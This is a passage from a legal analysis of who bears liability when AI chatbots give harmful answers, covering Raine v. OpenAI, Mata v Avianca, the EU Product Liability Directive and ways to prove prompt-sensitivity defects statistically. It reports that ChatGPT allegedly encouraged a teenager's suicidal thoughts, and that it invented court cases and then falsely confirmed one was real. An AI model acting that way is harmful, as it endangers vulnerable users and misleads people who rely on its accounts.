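OpenAI has made a more direct argument about the user in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and listed misuse, unauthorised use and unforeseeable use among the possible causes. It pointed to its terms, under which minors need a parent's consent and users must not use the service for self-harm or treat its output as their only source of truth. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

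An answer sets out a defendant's position and is not a ruling, so it can't show how courts treat the argument. American defendants also routinely list every defence they might need, because they risk losing any they leave out.

OpenAI's misuse argument is that the user should not have been having those conversations with ChatGPT at all, which is different from arguing that a better phrased message would have brought a better reply. A rule against a type of use can be fair if users know about it and the company enforces it. But it is hard for a company to call a use unforeseeable when its own terms forbid it by name, because it must have foreseen the use to write the rule. To decide whether OpenAI is liable, a court would still have to consider what caused the death and what safeguards were reasonable.

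Suno's defence had the same weakness. The company said that entering original lyrics was not a normal use of its product, but also that it had added filters to block it.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have been much less forgiving when the user is a professional. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing fake court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty.

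The judge punished the lawyers for failing to read the decisions they cited and for standing by them after the court and their opponents said they couldn't find them, not for writing a poor prompt. The judge also said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for help. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer was no substitute for looking in a legal database.

The High Court in London took the same approach in June 2025 in *Ayinde v. Haringey*. It said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and it referred lawyers in the two cases before it to their regulators.

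These rulings put a duty on the user, but they are weak evidence that users in general are to blame for bad answers. Lawyers owe this duty to the court whatever tool they use, and they have the training and databases to carry it out. The AI company wasn't a party to the New York case, so the judge didn't need to decide whether it shared the responsibility.

### What moved the courts

| Case | Field of law | Who was harmed | What weighed most on responsibility | Result |
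|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Copyright | Songwriters | Simple prompts that dictated no content | Against OpenAI, under appeal |
| GEMA v Suno | Copyright | Composers | Unchanged prompts with no musical instructions | Against Suno, not final |
| Publishers v Google | Business reputation | The publishers | A self-contained answer with no warning | Preliminary injunction against Google |
| Walters v OpenAI | Defamation | The person described | Specific warnings and a reader who knew better | For OpenAI |
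| Moffatt v Air Canada | Negligent misrepresentation | The user | The deployer's own website and an ordinary customer | Against Air Canada |
| Mata v Avianca | Professional sanctions | The court and the other side | The lawyers' duty to check | Penalty for the lawyers |

Whether the harmed person typed the prompt has not consistently decided who wins. Moffatt won even though he was the user. The German publishers and Walters had not typed the prompts, so nobody could say they should have asked better. That clearly helped the publishers, but it didn't help Walters.

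The user's knowledge explains more of the results. Riehl and the New York lawyers could check what ChatGPT told them, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't read the document. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the airline's chatbot. In the two copyright cases, the users' expertise didn't affect who had made the copies. GEMA's lawyers knew what they were looking for and still won, because they hadn't told the system what to write.

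These six cases, from three countries, were chosen to illustrate different arguments and are too few to establish a general rule. None of them involves the situation that matters most for prompt sensitivity, in which an ordinary user asks a complete question, gets a wrong answer and is harmed, and the company shows that another wording would have worked. A court that hears such a case will have to decide whether the user could have known beforehand that the other wording would work.

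## What liability statutes require and how a wording-dependent defect can be proved

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective chatbot can then claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The directive suits disputes about prompts better than the other laws discussed below, because its test for a defect allows for ordinary people's mistakes. But it covers only some kinds of loss, and it may not cover wrong information at all.

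### Products and losses under the Directive

The Directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. (The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, where lawyers disputed whether software was a product. It is hard to say which rules cover a chatbot launched in 2023 that now runs on a new model. A "substantial modification" makes a product new, but this generally requires a change that the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee and that alters or increases the danger. A company could argue that a routine upgrade meets neither condition.

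Both the developer and the deployer can be liable. A deployer that sells a chatbot under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model counts as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the design of the deployer's product caused the defect. This would probably cover a system prompt that makes a sound model give dangerous answers. Free chatbots are covered if a company offers them as part of its business.

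The Directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A patient whose brain haemorrhage gets worse after bad advice could claim. Someone whose AI assistant deletes their family photographs when asked to "clean up my desktop" could also claim, unless they can restore the files at no cost. Files used for work aren't covered, even if the owner also uses them privately.

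The Directive excludes purely financial loss, so the tenant who gives too little notice and owes another month's rent gets nothing under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the Directive doesn't change that. People can still sue over lost money under national contract or negligence law, but without the Directive's help with proof.

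### Whether a wrong answer is "information"

The Directive's recitals (introductory passages) state that information is not a product and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information, and cite a precedent under the 1985 rules. In the 2021 *Krone* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for hours instead of minutes.

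The claimant could reply that the defective product is the software, not the text. The Directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot generates its answers by running. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same advice for every reader, a chatbot may give safe advice to one patient and dangerous advice to another who asked the same thing. This inconsistency is a property of the system, and nobody could find it by reading one answer.

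The claimant's argument seems stronger, especially for a product sold to assess symptoms, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules. If courts accept the company's argument, the Directive would still cover an AI agent that deletes files but would do little for people who follow bad advice.

### Defects, disclaimers and the user's own fault

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so a chatbot that writes a good letter for one prompt wording and a dull letter for a different wording isn't defective in this sense.

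Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". The Directive's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. Typing errors, lay words for symptoms and a frightened tone are at least as predictable. Google tells customers in its guide that phrasings with the same meaning often produce different responses, so a developer could hardly call the problem unforeseeable.

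A company can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. That defence looks weak for prompt sensitivity, since anyone can test for it by running a list of paraphrased prompts. The company has a stronger defence against a claimant who points only to a newer, more consistent model, because the existence of a better product is not enough to make the older one defective.

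Disclaimers have limited effect. A warning is part of how a company presents its product, so courts consider it, but it can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and a line under every chat saying that AI can make mistakes is even less specific than such a list. A notice that a service can't assess emergencies, with the number to call, might change what people are entitled to expect, though less so if the chatbot assesses the emergency anyway.

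Under the Directive, terms of use can't exclude or limit the company's liability to an injured person, but they may still be evidence of what that person knew.

The company's liability may be reduced or removed if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. But a patient's phrasing may contribute to a dangerous answer without the patient having been careless. The Directive's example of fault is negligently failing to install an update, which is a precaution the person had been offered, whereas nobody offers patients a safe wording.

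Under the Directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the company's liability to the injured person. If a parent's phrasing leads a chatbot to give the wrong dose for a toddler, the parent appears to be a third party, so the toddler's compensation should stay the same. National law may let the company recover part of that compensation from the parent.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The company holds most of the evidence, such as the logs, the system prompt and the exact model version. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The company can also request the claimant's evidence, which might include other conversations about the same symptoms.

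In five situations the court presumes part of the case, and the company then has to rebut it.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | How it might apply to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't disclose relevant evidence | Defect | A company withholds its logs, though perhaps not one that has already deleted them |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm | Defect | The system lacks a logging function that the law requires |
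| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use | Defect | Hard to show if most answers are safe |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect | Causal link | A patient told to rest gets treatment too late |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The claim depends on the model's inner workings |

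For the last of these, claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. But prompt sensitivity is easier to demonstrate than most faults in AI. If the old model is still available and a thousand test runs cost little, a court may decide that proof isn't excessively difficult.

### How far the member states have got

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the member states must have in place by 9 December. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

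Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria closed a consultation on its draft on 12 November but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. People in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a private company under the Directive itself, although courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

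National laws are supposed to give the same level of protection but may differ on a few points. Finland won't let companies rely on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". If the EU's courts accept that language, the last presumption could be easier to use in those countries.

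### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they harm anyone. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or prioritise emergency calls. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. The instructions for use must state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A developer whose tests show that phrasing changes the results would therefore have to tell its customers.

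These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the resulting package, the AI omnibus, delayed a core part of the Act.

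The AI Act doesn't itself compensate injured people. But where its duties apply, if a company breaks a safety requirement meant to prevent the harm, its product is presumed defective under the Product Liability Directive. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about headaches is usually not a high-risk system, so this presumption would help few of its users even without the delay.

### England and the United States

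The Directive doesn't apply in England and Wales, where most claims about AI will depend on contract or negligence. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by a senior judge, published a legal statement drafted by the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, sets out how existing law would apply to harm that nobody intended. It is an expert opinion, so courts don't have to follow it.

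The statement comes close to the distinction between professionals and the public when it addresses the user's fault. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, a court can reduce damages for contributory negligence (the English name for comparative fault), but is less likely to find non-commercial users at fault than commercial ones. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) adds that businesses can't avoid responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information, while developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain.

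Liability therefore depends largely on whether the developer had to foresee the patient's exact message or only that some descriptions of an emergency would get worse advice. For systems that act on their own, Enyo Law reports the broader approach, under which the developer or deployer is liable unless acts "of the kind in question" were unforeseeable.

English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the statement accepts that other tests may apply when this one is impractical. One covers cases where several wrongdoers each contribute to harm that would have occurred anyway. That test could help if a developer's unstable model and a deployer's careless system prompt each contributed, but a patient who phrased a question unluckily isn't a wrongdoer.

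California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of anyone else, so a company can still argue that the prompt caused the harm.

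A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would go further by classifying AI systems as products and letting people sue over defective ones in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### What a thousand test runs can prove

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a sudden, severe headache. It tells them to lie down in a dark room, and they suffer brain damage from a haemorrhage. The company produces another wording that gets the right advice. The patient's expert then collects 50 ordinary ways of describing the same symptoms, runs each 20 times on the same version of the product, and has doctors grade the answers without seeing the wordings. Of the 1,000 answers, 60, or 6%, are dangerous. (The case and its figures are invented.)

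The same 6% can come from very different patterns:

| | Every wording fails 6% of the time | Three wordings always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 60 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
| Wordings with at least one dangerous answer | About 35 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| 95% confidence interval for the failure rate | 4.6–7.7% | 1.3–16.5% |

The second interval is wider because repeated runs of one wording aren't independent. Neither interval applies to real patients unless the 50 wordings fairly represent what those patients write.

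The company's better wording proves very little, since even a wording no safer than the average would get safe advice on 94% of tries.

The test shows that the failure can recur in ordinary use. No statute sets an acceptable failure rate, so to find a defect the court still has to decide what safety people are entitled to expect. Missing a haemorrhage in 6% of cases seems hard to defend in a product sold to assess symptoms. A general chatbot might have a better defence if it regularly tells people with sudden symptoms to call a doctor. Evidence that competing products fail in 0.5% of the same runs would help the patient, but it wouldn't be enough to prove a defect on its own.

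Grading errors could also inflate the failure rate. If the graders wrongly marked 2% of the safe answers as dangerous, about 19 of the 60 failures would be false alarms and the true rate would be about 4%. A second group of doctors should therefore read all 60.

**Causation.** A saved conversation proves that the patient got the dangerous advice, even if the failure never recurs. Without a record, the test can't prove this, because 94% of the answers were safe. But it might make the claim plausible enough for a court to order the company to disclose its logs.

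The patient also has to show that better advice would have prevented the harm. Suppose 70% of people told to rest stay at home, and 30% of those told to get emergency care do. For a patient who stayed at home after bad advice, the chance that good advice would have led them to seek care is 57% ((70 − 30)/70). If prompt treatment prevents the brain damage only half the time, the chance that good advice would have prevented the harm falls to 29%. Where a claimant must show that good advice would more likely than not have prevented the harm, the patient could prove the defect and still lose. The Directive presumes the causal link when the harm is typical of the defect, but the company could use figures like these to rebut that presumption.

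**The patient's own fault.** Suppose the patient's own message was one of the 50 and got dangerous answers in 6 of its 20 runs, while the other 49 messages got them in 54 of 980, or 5.5%. If the patient's message had a true failure rate of 6%, six or more failures in 20 runs would happen less than once in 1,000 such tests, so the wording probably made a difference. But that isn't evidence of carelessness unless the patient could have known that the message was riskier than the others. The company could still argue that the patient ignored a follow-up question or a specific warning, which the test doesn't address.

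All of this requires the old model, which the company may have replaced within months. The Directive gives people three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with a general limit of ten years from the product's release. Testing the new version shows little about the old one. If the company still has the old version, the court could order it to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from existing records. It is less clear whether the court could make the company restart a withdrawn model and run new tests on it.

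When the old model is gone, the deployer's logs are the best substitute. An expert could search them for other people who described similar symptoms to that version and count how many got dangerous advice. Their messages would be better evidence than paraphrases in one respect, because real patients wrote them. But someone would have to remove personal details first, and there might be too few similar messages to give a useful rate.

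### Rules that could make these cases easier to decide

The first four rules in the table are hypothetical and are included for comparison. The fifth is an actual demand made in the European Parliament.

| Rule | What it builds on | Effect on the headache case |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose damages over a prompt only if it was unclear or deliberately misleading | Existing rules on comparative fault | The company can't reduce the damages because of an ordinary, complete question |
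| Companies must keep logs and old model versions | The AI Act's logging duties | Experts can rerun the message on the same model |
| Published reliability figures count as warranties | Contract law | A deployer can sue if the model fails more often than its developer stated |
| Makers that tested ordinary wordings get legal protection | Defences based on reasonable care | The patient loses if the company's testing was adequate |
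| The EU revives its AI liability directive | A 2022 proposal | Claims based on carelessness become easier to prove |

The limit on comparative fault would stop companies from reducing damages by pointing to a better wording found afterwards. Users can be careless in other ways, such as ignoring a question from the chatbot or following plainly absurd advice, so the limit should cover only the wording of the request and leave other carelessness to the ordinary rules. Courts would also need a test for whether a prompt is "unclear", or companies would call every failed prompt unclear. Showing the prompt to several competent readers would be a reasonable one.

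A duty to keep records would probably help most, because without them neither side can properly test its case. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, far less than the three years people have in which to sue. Storing text is cheap, so the serious objection is privacy. A company that keeps every conversation for ten years holds a vast collection of medical and personal secrets. It could instead give each user a downloadable record of the exact text, the time and the model version, and keep only the model and the system prompts itself. That would protect people who save their records, but many won't think to save them until it is too late.

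Treating published figures as warranties would give buyers a remedy for exaggerated claims. If a developer states a failure rate of 2% and a deployer finds 60 failures in 1,000 varied and representative requests, the deployer has a strong case. A patient who received one dangerous answer would not, because a single failure is consistent with a true rate of 2%. Developers might respond by publishing nothing, so the rule would work only if they had to publish the figures.

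A rule protecting makers that test would reward the work that prevents failures and reduce the risk that companies refuse useful questions. But even a good test leaves some failures. If a million people asked about dangerous symptoms and the failure rate was just under 1%, almost 10,000 of them would get bad advice, and the rule would leave those it injured without compensation. Companies would also have a reason to choose easy wordings for their tests. EU countries couldn't adopt such a rule for claims under the Directive, which bars national laws that limit a company's liability or depart from the common level of protection.

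In 2025, the Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability directive, which was mainly meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Such claims can include some of the financial losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Stanciuc quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable". The comparison fits injuries, which the Product Liability Directive already covers, better than it fits a tenant's loss of a month's rent. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Companies can be fined under the Act, but the tenant would still have to recover the rent under national law.
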